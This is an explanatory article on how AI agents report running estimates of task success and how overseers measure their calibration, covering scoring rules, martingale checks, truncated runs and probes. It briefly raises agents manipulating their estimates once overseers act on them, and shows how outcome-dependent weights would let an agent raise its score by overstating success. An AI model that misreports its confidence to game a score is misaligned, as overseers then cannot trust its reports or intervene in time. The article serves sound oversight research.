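# Running estimates of task success reported by AI agents during long tasks

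## What a running success estimate is and how its accuracy is measured

A running success estimate is a probability that an AI agent will complete its task successfully, updated as the agent works. An AI agent here is a language model that can use tools to read files, run commands or search the web, and then choose its next action based on the results. A task may take dozens of actions, and a failed attempt can use a lot of time and computing power before anyone learns that it has failed. A running estimate might let someone step in sooner.

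In a hypothetical run, a coding agent receives a bug report from an open-source Python project and has a limit of 70 tool calls. After every call, it receives an automatic message with the number of calls used and a request to estimate how likely it is to fix the bug with the rest. After its fifth call, the agent has found the file where the error arises, and it answers 70%. After the twentieth, it has written a fix and answers 85%. Its own test then fails, and it lowers its answer to 60%. By the thirty-fifth call, the test passes and it answers 90%. The agent submits its work, but the attempt counts as a failure because a test in the project's test suite that used to pass now fails. The figures are invented, but Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) used the same procedure on real bug reports in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*

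Each tool call in this example is a step. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task (papers also call it a trajectory, rollout, episode or trial). A prefix is the part of a run that has happened so far, so the agent's answer of 60% is based on a prefix that includes a failed test. The overseer is the person or system entitled to interrupt the agent, such as an engineer or a program that pauses the run when the estimate falls too low.

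The outcome is whether the run succeeded, which the agent's own claim does not settle. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent announces a booking, but the run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark, a collection of real issues from Python projects, accepts a bug fix only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. A success estimate is therefore a forecast of the grader's result, and a bad grader will make a good forecast look wrong. Anthropic describes a run in which its Claude Opus 4.5 model found a loophole in a booking policy and got the user a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the test as written scored the run as a failure. If the agent had estimated a 95% chance of success, it would have looked overconfident for reasons that have little to do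 with how well it judged its own work.

The estimate concerns the whole run, unlike confidence in the current step. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, defines the target as the probability that the run eventually succeeds given its history so far. One practical reason for estimating success over the whole run is that a long task usually allows many routes to the goal, so it is often unclear whether a single step was correct.

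Multiplying the agent's confidence in each step does not produce the estimate either, because the steps can depend on each other. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show this with a coin toss. Suppose a run needs two steps to succeed and each succeeds half the time, so the product is one quarter. If both steps succeed when the coin lands heads, the run succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails on the same toss, the run never succeeds.

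### From P(IK) to P(IS)

Before agents became common, researchers were already asking language models how likely they were to succeed. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) defined P(IK), "probability that I know", as the probability that a model will answer a given question correctly. They estimated its true value by sampling 30 answers to a question. If 20 were right, the true P(IK) for that question was about two thirds. To teach a model to predict this number, they added a small output layer and trained it on 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They distinguished P(IK) from P(True), the probability that a particular answer already given is correct.

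A high P(IK) does not always mean that a model knows the answer. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks integers at random. Kadavath and colleagues also acknowledged that a model might learn how hard questions are in general, rather than which ones it can answer itself. The same may be true of agents' estimates.

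Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extended the idea to work that takes many steps. Their P(IS), "probability that I succeed", is

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | the information available when someone asks)

where the vertical bar reads "given". The "I" is somewhat loose here. In their experiments a separate agent, running on the same model as the one doing the work, produces the estimate, whereas Barkan and colleagues put the question to the working agent itself.

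The last term in the formula changes as the work goes on, and so does the decision the estimate can inform. Before the work starts, an estimate can help someone decide whether to attempt the task, or which of several tasks to give a limited computing budget. At this stage, Kaddour and colleagues let the estimating agent read the task description and the code but not run or change anything, so that it could not start solving the task and then base its estimate on a partial solution.

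During the work, the estimator also has the prefix, and the decision is whether to let the run continue, have the agent check something, or hand over to a human. After the agent submits, the estimator also has the finished work, and the decision is whether to accept it or send it to a reviewer.

These decisions do not all depend on the same evidence. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that a task's difficulty helps determine whether to attempt it or how much computation to give it. Deciding to interrupt a run requires signs that this particular run is likely to fail while another attempt at the same task might succeed.

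### Measuring accuracy on ten runs

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an overseer has records of ten runs by one agent, each on a different bug, and looks up the success estimate the agent gave after the twentieth tool call of each run.

| Run | Estimate after step 20 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | success |
| 2 | 50% | failure |
| 3 | 90% | failure |
| 4 | 90% | success |
| 5 | 50% | failure |
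| 6 | 50% | success |
| 7 | 90% | success |
| 8 | 50% | failure |
| 9 | 90% | failure |
| 10 | 50% | failure |

Four of the ten runs succeeded, so the base rate is 40%. The agent's average estimate was 70%. Kaddour and colleagues measure overconfidence as the difference between the two, here 30 percentage points.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the runs given a 70% chance of success should succeed. This agent gave 90% to five runs, of which three succeeded (60%), and 50% to five others, of which one succeeded (20%), so its estimates were 30 points too high in both groups. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is computed by sorting runs into bins by stated confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and averaging those gaps, weighting each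 bin by its number of runs. The ECE here is 0.30.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to runs that succeed than to runs that fail. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. For example, four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. If the success has the higher estimate in 12 pairs, the two are tied in 10, and the failure has the higher estimate in 2, the AUROC is (12 + 10/2) / 24, or about 0.71. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

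The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over runs, and lower is better. Run 1 contributes (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and run 3 contributes (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The average over all ten runs is 0.29. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true estimate.

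The three measures come apart once other forecasts for the same ten runs stand beside the agent's.

| Estimates for the ten runs | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the agent reported them | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 80% on every run | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 40% on every run | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| The agent's reports minus 30 points | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

An agent that answers 80% on every run has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, whatever the base rate, because every success ties with every failure. If eight runs in ten succeeded, that answer would be perfectly calibrated, but the overseer still couldn't use it to tell a good run from a bad one. The row for 40% shows the same result at the actual base rate, where the ECE is zero but the estimate doesn't separate successes from failures.

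That row also has a better Brier score than the agent's own reports, even though the agent can partly tell its runs apart. A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973, and that Lin and colleagues recommend keeping in mind, explains why. The score starts from a term fixed by the base rate (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24), adds 0.09 for this agent's miscalibration, and subtracts 0.04 for how well it separates runs with different success rates. The agent's inflated estimates therefore worsened its score more than its ranking of runs improved it. The base-rate term also makes a raw Brier score hard to interpret alone. On tasks where only one run in ten succeeds, always answering 10% scores 0.09, which looks excellent but requires no insight into any particular run.

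Subtracting 30 points from each report fully corrects the calibration, because the agent's reports were too high by the same amount in both groups. The AUROC does not change. As Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) note in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order preserves the AUROC. An agent that succeeded 60% of the time when it reported 90%, and 50% of the time when it reported 50%, would need a different correction at each level.

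The correction matters when an overseer acts on the number itself. For example, a rule that interrupts any run with an estimate below 50% would not interrupt any runs if applied to the original reports. With the corrected reports, it would interrupt five runs, four of which were going to fail and one of which, run 6, would have succeeded. An overseer who had learned the agent's habits could get the same result from the original reports by raising the threshold to 60%. An overseer can therefore often fix poor calibration without changing the agent, given a record of past runs and some confidence that new tasks resemble the old ones. But no threshold or correction of this kind can separate run 6 from the four failures, because all five originally received the same 50% estimate.

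The distinction also helps in judging methods meant to improve agents' estimates. A new prompt that makes an agent more cautious may improve its calibration simply by lowering every estimate. Kaddour and colleagues check for this by comparing how far the estimates drop on successful and failed runs. If the drops are similar, the prompt has only shifted the estimates uniformly, which simple arithmetic could also do. A larger drop on failed runs means the new estimates contain information that the old ones lacked.

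### What the measures can hide

ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins. An agent might give 10% to runs 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9 and 70% to the others. Its average estimate is 40%, equal to the base rate, so a single bin yields an ECE of zero. Two bins yield 0.50, because the estimates are 50 points too low for the first group and 50 points too high for the second. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each, while Hathidara uses ten bins of equal width. Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which method scores best.

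Small samples also make accuracy hard to measure. If run 3 had succeeded, the AUROC in the example would have been 0.80 instead of 0.71. The example's ten runs are far too few to judge an agent and serve only to show the calculation.

Measuring a running estimate's accuracy also requires specifying a point in the run. Lin and colleagues require calibration at each checkpoint separately, because pooling all steps lets overconfidence late in runs cancel out underconfidence early on. However, only runs that last until step 30 have an estimate at step 30, so later measurements cover fewer runs and a different mix of tasks. Barkan and colleagues therefore carry a finished run's last estimate forward, so that every step is measured on the same tasks.

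Kaddour and colleagues instead ask for the estimate at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run's total steps. This puts long and short runs on one scale, but the total is unknown until the run ends. An overseer watching live has to act knowing only that the agent has taken, say, 20 steps.

An overseer who relies on a running success estimate needs to know three things. The first is whether the estimate is accurate, in both level and ranking, early enough to be useful. The second is whether it can guide intervention, given that interrupting a run has drawbacks and may spoil one that would have succeeded. The third is whether the agent can manipulate the estimate once people stop runs with low estimates and leave those with high estimates unchecked.

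## How a truthful estimate should move during a task

At every step of a run there is a correct value for the agent's estimate, given what the agent has seen so far. Raghu and colleagues write it as

q_t = P(Y = 1 | H_t)

where Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and H_t is the history up to step t, including the task description. To picture q_t, imagine saving the run at step t, restarting it many times from that point and counting how many continuations succeed. If 60 out of 100 do, q_t is about 60%. The agent's reported number may be quite different.

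The target depends on the agent and the conditions it works under. A stronger model taking over at step 20 would have a different chance of success from the same prefix, and so would the same model with fewer tool calls left. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026), which trains language models to judge whether they have enough evidence to answer a question, likewise treats a measured success rate as specific to the model that gave the answers.

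The correct estimate also depends on what the overseer will do. Suppose a coding agent would succeed 40% of the time from its current state if left alone. If an engineer stops every run whose chance of success falls below 50%, this run has no chance. If the engineer offers a good hint instead, its chance might be 70%. Anyone who asks for an estimate should therefore specify which case they mean. The chance of success without intervention is a more stable target, but estimates of it can be checked only on runs that the overseer leaves alone.

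### Measuring the target by restarting runs

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restarts runs in this way. It restores the agent's recorded messages, the exact state of its environment and its remaining step budget, then continues with a new random seed, so that from the agent's side the same run resumes. It drops any run whose replayed steps don't reproduce what the agent originally saw, apart from harmless differences such as timestamps and temporary file paths. As a control, it compares continuations from the first step with ordinary runs of the same task.

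*Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) restarted an agent that repairs faults in emulated computer networks, running four continuations from each saved state. Of 102 states saved just before an action under study, 85 led to a repair in none of the four continuations and 16 led to one in all four. The outcome for this agent was usually close to settled by that point.

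However, four continuations give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. If the true chance is 20%, all four will fail about 41% of the time. The standard error can be as high as 25 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many continuations. Restarting from every action in 30 recorded runs would have taken an estimated 6,000 hours of GPU time. Restarting is therefore a way to check estimates afterwards on a sample of runs, and it requires a grader that knows the right answer.

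The success rate measured by restarting from a saved state can also differ from the agent's best possible estimate, because the saved state contains facts the agent hasn't seen. For example, after the coding agent submits its fix, every continuation ends the same way, so the measured rate is either 0% or 100%. But the agent hasn't seen the project's full test suite. If 80% of the submissions that look this good to it pass, its best estimate is still 80%.

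### Why the next change should average zero

A truthful estimate can rise after a test passes and fall after a mistake. But the agent should not be able to tell in advance that its estimate will, on average, go up or go down. If it is at 60% now and expects to average 50% after running the tests, it already has reason to report 50%. In symbols,

E[q_(t+1) | H_t] = q_t

where E stands for the average over everything that could happen next. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

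A truthful estimate should change by zero on average, but the most likely direction of its next change may still be obvious. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe. If three weeks remain and he has an even chance of a gaffe each week, his chance of winning starts at 1/8, doubles after every clean week and drops to zero after a gaffe. If the weekly chance of a gaffe were 5%, the average change would still be zero, but his chance of winning would rise slightly in most weeks and very occasionally collapse.

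When any serious mistake would make a task fail, an agent's estimate of success should rise as it gets through more of the task without one. A steady rise in a single run is therefore not evidence of bias.

Averages over many runs are more revealing. If all the estimates are truthful, their average at step 5 equals their average at step 30, and both equal the base rate. An average that starts at 70% and ends at 50% must have been wrong at one of those points or both, whatever happened in the individual runs. (How far agents' estimates really drift is a matter for the evidence on their accuracy.)

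The comparison has to use the same runs throughout. Barkan and colleagues do this by carrying a finished run's last estimate forward. If the set of runs changes, the average can drift even when every estimate is truthful. In the election example, the average chance among politicians still in the race rises from 1/8 to 1/4 to 1/2 because the losers are no longer counted. Counting them at zero keeps the average at 1/8 every week.

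### How much an estimate should move

The martingale property also limits how much an estimate should move. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement by the squared change in the estimate, and uncertainty by q(1 − q), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0 or 100%. They show that for a truthful forecaster the two are linked:

E[(q_(t+1) − q_t)²] = E[q_t(1 − q_t) − q_(t+1)(1 − q_(t+1))]

For a truthful estimate p, the expected movement, measured as the squared change in p, equals the expected fall in uncertainty, measured as p × (1 − p). Suppose an agent's estimate is 0.6 and it is about to run a test that will move the estimate to 0.9 or 0.3 with equal chance. Either way the estimate changes by 0.3, so the movement is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty starts at 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and becomes either 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 or 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which average 0.15. The expected fall is therefore 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09,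 the same as the movement.

In the proof, subtracting the fall in uncertainty from the squared change leaves (2q_t − 1)(q_t − q_(t+1)). The agent already knows the first factor at step t, and the second averages zero because the estimate is a martingale, so the product also averages zero.

No uncertainty remains once the outcome is known, so the expected movement over a whole run, including the final jump to 0 or 1, must equal the uncertainty at the start. In the example, that total is 0.24, and the first test accounts for 0.09 of it.

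Too much movement in the estimate means that the agent keeps revising it without learning a corresponding amount. For example, an agent that swings between 80% and 40% each time a test passes or fails may be overreacting to the latest result or forgetting what it learned earlier. Too little movement suggests that the agent underreacts to new evidence or interprets that evidence to fit its existing view.

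A single run can reveal excessive movement. For an estimate that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement (the sum of squared changes) has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07 if the forecaster is rational. Thirteen swings of 40 points would exceed that. There is no equivalent test for too little movement in one run, because a truthful estimate can rise to 100% in tiny steps, as a candidate's chance of winning might during a long election campaign without a gaffe.

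With many runs, an analyst can divide total movement by the total fall in uncertainty and check whether the ratio is close to 1. As a rule of thumb, the standard statistical test needs total movement of at least 3, or about 13 complete runs that start at 60%. Augenblick and Rabin applied the measure to more than 3,000 human forecasters of geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified.

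Some errors are easier to detect with the ratio than others. In one simulation, the estimates of a forecaster who partly discounted earlier evidence moved 2.4 times as much as the fall in uncertainty warranted. A forecaster who exaggerated earlier evidence to a similar degree had a ratio of 0.9, which would be much harder to notice.

Random noise in the reports also adds movement. If each report is off by an independent error with variance σ², the expected excess is 2σ² per step. For an agent whose estimate stays near the middle of the scale for 50 steps, errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points would add about 0.25 of movement, as much as a truthful estimate starting at 50% should move over the whole run. Augenblick and Rabin found only small effects from moderate noise, but their simulated beliefs had 20 steps and often moved quickly toward certainty, where there is less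 room for error. Analysts of long agent runs should probably estimate the noise first, for instance by asking for the same estimate several times.

### Consistent estimates can still be wrong

An agent that reports 80% at every step passes the movement test, because its estimate never moves and never becomes more certain. The problem shows up when the outcome is counted as a final estimate of 100% for success or 0% for failure. If only 40% of runs succeed, the final jump is 0.2 in the successes and 0.8 in the failures, so the average squared movement is 0.40, while the uncertainty at 80% was only 0.16.

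Checking an agent's calibration separately at steps 10, 20 and 30 can miss estimates that move too much. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster who remembers only the latest piece of evidence but interprets it correctly. Her forecasts are calibrated at every point, yet she changes her mind far too much.

Others have applied similar checks to language models. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's starting belief predicts which way that belief will move during reasoning or debate. If high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, the model is becoming entrenched. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied both this score and the movement test to agents' beliefs about which options to choose in a search. Both checks could also be used on success estimates.

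In *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) propose a more general test for repeated forecasts of a single outcome. They call a sequence calibrated if each forecast gives the right probabilities in light of all the forecasts so far. They prove that a sequence is calibrated exactly when the forecasts, followed by the outcome, form a martingale.

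The test treats each forecast as a prediction of the next one. Suppose an agent reports 60% and then 90%. The analyst draws an imaginary outcome with a 90% chance of success and compares it with the earlier forecast of 60%. If the sequence is calibrated, imaginary outcomes drawn after forecasts of 60% will be successes 60% of the time. To combine forecasts at different levels, the analyst converts each outcome into a number between 0 and 1. After a forecast of 60%, a failure becomes a random number between 0 and 0.4, and a success becomes one between 0.4 and 1. If the sequence is calibrated, these numbers are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, which the analyst can check with standard statistical tests.

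Wilkinson and Ferro give the example of a forecaster who is reluctant to change too much, and so reports the midpoint between the previous forecast and the best current one. If an agent with this habit reported an 80% chance of success and a failed test then reduced the true chance to 40%, it would report 60%, then 50%, then 45%, even if it learned nothing more. Anyone who knew the habit could predict the last two changes from the first, and an overseer waiting for the estimate to fall below 50% would get the warning two reports late.

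Wilkinson and Ferro stress that their test mainly checks whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. Replacing the real outcome with an unrelated one would change only the last number in the sequence. They also construct a sequence of forecasts that passes when the test compares neighboring forecasts, even though the first and third are inconsistent with each other. An overseer therefore also needs a score that compares every estimate with the actual outcome.

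### Scoring every estimate in a run

The Brier score shows why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty. If the true chance is q and the agent reports F, the expected squared error is

q(1 − F)² + (1 − q)F² = q(1 − q) + (F − q)²

The agent can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if the agent reports F = q. If the true chance of success is 60%, the honest report has an expected error of 0.24, while a report of 90% has an expected error of 0.33. The rule is *strictly* proper because only the honest report minimizes the expected error.

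The Trajectory Proper Score (TPS) of Raghu and colleagues applies such a rule at every step and adds up the results:

TPS = Σ w_t S(F_t, Y)

Here F_t is the estimate reported at step t, S is any strictly proper scoring rule written so that higher scores are better, and the weights w_t are positive numbers that the evaluator chooses in advance. The default weights are larger for early steps, where a warning is most useful. In a ten-step run, the first estimate counts ten times as much as the last.

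The TPS is strictly proper because each step has its own term. Given the history at step t, the expected value of that step's term is highest when the agent reports q_t, and a false report at one step can't improve the term for another. The estimates are far from independent because they all concern the same outcome, but the expected total is still the sum of the expected terms. The argument assumes that the reports don't influence the run, which may no longer hold once an overseer acts on them.

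The weights also must not depend on how the run turns out. Raghu and colleagues prove their result for a fixed number of steps, but in their experiments they base the weights on each run's actual length. This can matter a lot if failures take longer. Suppose successful runs last 10 steps, failed runs last 30, and the true chance of success at the first step is 50%. Under the default weights, the first estimate counts almost three times as much in a success as in a failure, so the agent would maximize its expected score by reporting about 74%. Basing the weights on the step limit, which is known beforehand, would avoid this.

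Earlier evaluation methods reduce each run to a single number, such as the last, lowest or average estimate, and then score that number. If only the last estimate counts, the agent can report anything before then without affecting its score. Averaging can give an honest agent a worse score than one that exaggerates. Raghu and colleagues give the example of a true chance that starts at 0.5 and then moves to 0.7 or 0.3. An honest agent's average is 0.6 or 0.4. An agent that exaggerates its second report to 0.9 or 0.1 averages 0.7 or 0.3, which matches the true chance at the end and so gets a better Brier score.

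Trajectory ECE measures calibration after collapsing each run in this way. It has the same weakness as ordinary ECE, because an agent that reports the base rate for every run gets a perfect score.

Raghu and colleagues tested whether the choice of score matters in practice by having Google's Gemma 4 31B model report its chance of success at every step on four benchmarks. On Tau2-Bench, which simulates customer service, 44% of the 201 completed runs succeeded, but the model's reports clustered at 90%, 95% and 100%. The researchers then recalibrated the reports using outcomes from other runs, which changed those values to 33%, 34% and 47%.

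| Estimates on Tau2-Bench | AUROC | TPS (Brier) | TPS (log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 0.62 | −0.54 | −6.35 |
| Recalibrated | 0.61 | −0.24 | −0.68 |
| Base rate at every step | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.69 |

Both TPS columns are better when closer to zero. The log version scores a report as the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the actual outcome. Recalibration hardly changed AUROC, because it had little effect on the order of the runs, but it greatly improved both versions of the TPS. The improvement in the log version looks especially large partly because a report of 100% on a failed run would score minus infinity. Raghu and colleagues capped reports at 99.9999%, but a report at that cap still scores −13.8 if the run fails.

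Even after recalibration, the model's estimates scored barely better than giving every run the base rate of 44%. The experiments used one model and one way of prompting it, so they are stronger evidence about the scores than about agents in general.

### Runs that end before the outcome is known

None of these scores can be calculated without an outcome, and some runs stop before there is one. A run stopped by a step limit may still have an outcome, depending on what the agent was estimating. If it was estimating its chance of fixing a bug within 70 tool calls, a run that reaches that limit without a fix has failed. If it was estimating its chance of fixing the bug eventually, the outcome of the same run is missing.

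Discarding unfinished runs can distort the results. On WebShop, a simulated online store, 145 of Gemma's 500 runs reached the 30-step limit, while the 163 completed runs took about 10 steps on average. The model's confidence was almost the same in both groups. Evaluating only the completed runs would leave out the long ones, which were probably harder.

Raghu and colleagues show that evaluators can handle a fixed limit under two assumptions. For a given task, the limit must not depend on when the run would have finished, and once the prefix is known, learning that the run stopped must not change its estimated chance of success. A limit set in advance for every run plausibly meets both. The evaluator can then replace the missing outcome with the chance of success at the point where the run stopped. For example, a run with a 24% chance at that point counts as 24% of a success and 76% of a failure.

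Continuing a run several times from the same point gives an estimate of its chance of success from there. Raghu and colleagues continued each of 87 runs up to ten times after it had reached a seven-step limit on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. On average, 24% of the continuations succeeded. About two thirds of the 87 runs had no successful continuations, but 23% of the 87 succeeded in more than half of theirs.

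Counting all unfinished runs as failures takes less compute, but it changes the target to the chance of succeeding before the limit. It also makes low estimates look more accurate than they are. On the HotpotQA runs, the recalibrated estimates had a log score of −0.47 when every unfinished run counted as a failure, and −0.57 when the missing chances of success came from restarts.

These methods don't work when a run stops because it is going badly. Raghu and colleagues excluded another 192 WebShop runs that ended when the model produced output the software couldn't read, since such errors may be a sign of trouble. The methods also don't work when an overseer stops runs that look likely to fail.

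In the earlier example of ten runs, the corrected estimates were 60% for five runs and 20% for the other five. If the overseer stops every run below 50%, only the first five finish. Three of them succeed, so the agent's success rate appears to be 60% instead of 40%, and the overseer can't check whether 20% was the right estimate for the others. Counting the stopped runs as failures is worse, because the 20% then looks too high and recalibration lowers it toward zero. Stopping those runs then seems more justified, although one of them would have succeeded.

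Raghu and colleagues suggest borrowing statistical methods that give extra weight to finished runs resembling the ones that were stopped. These methods work only if some runs with low estimates finish. An overseer could ensure this by letting a random share of them continue, though this would use the computing time that stopping them would have saved.

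## Ways of getting the estimate out of an agent

The estimate scored in all these tests can come from the agent's own words, the probabilities the model assigned to those words, or the model's internal activations. Some of these sources require much more access to the model than others, and one works only after the run ends.

| Source of the estimate | What it needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| A number written beside each action | the agent's text | a few tokens per step |
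| A separate question after each step | the agent's text | one short model call per step |
| A fresh copy of the model that reads the prefix | the prefix and the same model | one call per step, plus reading the prefix |
| Token probabilities | a model that returns them, and past runs with known outcomes | almost none |
| A linear probe | internal activations, and past runs with known outcomes | almost none |
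| Agreement among repeated runs | the final answers | several complete runs |

### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to tell the agent to write its estimate as a percentage beside every action. But each estimate then becomes part of the context for later steps. An agent that wrote 85% at the last step will read that figure before writing the next one, and may stay close to it. It may also work differently after stating that it has nearly finished.

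The overseer can ask a separate question after each step, as Barkan and colleagues do, and specify exactly what the estimate is about, such as fixing the bug within 70 tool calls. The software can also delete the question and answer before the agent continues, so that they don't affect the rest of the run. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) record a whole run first, then show the same model each prefix of the run and ask for its forecast. They were studying how much computation agents expect to use, and questions asked during the run would have added to the total.

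A copy of the model, given exactly the same conversation text, is in the same position as the agent to estimate success. This is because all that a language model carries from one step to the next is that text and stored calculations based on it.

In practice, a fresh copy often gets a different context from the original agent's. Its instructions may be to judge another agent's work, and its transcript may leave out that agent's private reasoning. The new role could make it more critical, but without the reasoning it may not learn that a confident-looking step was a guess. Fresh copies can also use many tokens. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and a new copy reads the whole transcript so far after each of 50 steps, the copies read about 1.3 million tokens in total.

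### Probabilities, activations and repeated runs

Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of one), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. On multiple-choice questions, these probabilities give a confidence directly. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) takes the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescales them to add up to 1 and uses the largest as the confidence.

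An agent's step may contain hundreds of tokens, and their probabilities measure how likely the model was to write each one, not whether the action will help. For example, a model can assign a probability near 1 to every token in a command that deletes the wrong file.

The probabilities may also be unavailable or uninformative. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, had no probabilities for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. Models that reasoned at length before answering tended to put nearly all the probability on one answer, so there was little variation to use.

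A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model as it processes text. A researcher records these activations on past runs and fits the weights so that the sum predicts success. The probe can then give an estimate at any step, but outsiders can build one only for models whose weights are public, and a new model needs a new probe. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the model's stated confidence was near chance. (Using probes to stop runs raises further problems, which come later.)

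An overseer can also run the agent several times and compare the results. If eight of ten attempts at a research question return the same answer, the overseer might give that answer an 80% chance of being right, although all ten attempts can share the same mistake. Midway through a run, there are no answers to compare. By step 20 the ten attempts will have taken different routes, and disagreement about the next command may only mean that several good routes exist. Continuing several times from the same point in one run avoids mixing different histories, but it takes too much compute for routine use during a run.

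### From token probabilities to a calibrated estimate

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, turn the token probabilities from a whole run into an estimate of success. Their method first summarizes the run in 48 numbers, or features:

- 19 describe how confidence changes, such as the average in the last step minus the average in the first.
- 14 describe the first and last steps.
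- 10 describe how steady the probabilities are within and across steps.
- 5 count steps and tokens.

A logistic regression then combines them:

C = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of features, w holds a weight for each, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers fit w and b to runs with known outcomes. In one version, a penalty sets many weights to zero and leaves about 5 to 23 features, depending on the benchmark. They chose a simple model because labelled runs are expensive. Neural networks trained on 100 to 400 runs had larger and more variable errors.

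Tests of the method covered eight benchmarks, mostly with 500 tasks each, and used agents that could write Python code and search the web. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers and, on a sample, agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time. The table shows results on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, HLE). Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

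| Method | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the final answer | 0.66 / 0.12 | 0.59 / 0.45 | 0.61 / 0.66 |
| Average token confidence in the last step | 0.70 / 0.10 | 0.61 / 0.42 | 0.60 / 0.69 |
| The same, recalibrated | 0.70 / 0.07 | 0.61 / 0.14 | 0.63 / 0.44 |
| Logistic regression, reduced features | 0.75 / 0.07 | 0.71 / 0.10 | 0.64 / 0.03 |

The calibration figures favor the regression because it learned from outcomes on the same benchmark, while the stated confidence in the table was uncorrected. AUROC is a fairer comparison because recalibration barely affects it. The regression's AUROC was 0.03 to 0.11 higher than that of stated confidence, a modest gain. On HLE, the regression had an excellent ECE but only weakly distinguished successes from failures.

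The AUROC of the reduced version ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 across the eight benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues pooled 3,446 runs from seven of them, the full set of features reached 0.84, and the five features that only count steps and tokens reached 0.78 alone. Some of that performance may come from recognizing which benchmark a run belongs to, since long runs are more likely to come from hard benchmarks.

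A regression fitted on one benchmark sometimes worked on another. One trained on SimpleQA did as well on HotpotQA as one trained on HotpotQA. But a regression trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, had an ECE of 0.50 on HLE, compared with 0.03 for one trained on HLE. Its AUROC was the same, so it separated successes from failures equally well, but its estimates were far from the actual success rates. A regression trained on seven benchmarks did better on the eighth, GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks with several tools. Its ECE was better than that of a regression trained on GAIA's 165 tasks (0.12 against 0.14), though its AUROC was worse (0.65 against 0.69).

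As tested, the method needs complete runs, because many features depend on the last step or the total length. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor can't get worse as it gets more of a run, but this doesn't establish how well a regression fitted to partial runs would do at step 20. Computing time would not be an obstacle, since the features of a 2,000-token run take less than 10 milliseconds to calculate.

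### What a stated number rests on

An agent's estimate of "70%" might reflect an internal signal about this attempt, visible evidence such as a passing test, or just a general impression of how hard such tasks are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether stated confidence merely repeats the answer's token probabilities or also includes an evaluation of the answer. It found that models compute a confidence signal while answering, before anyone asks for it, and that this signal explains part of the stated number that token probabilities don't.

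Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether such signals affect what models do. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured token-probability confidence and stated confidence. Then they repeated the questions with an added option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them. Its token-probability confidence from the first round predicted which questions it abstained on much better than the questions' difficulty or topic did.

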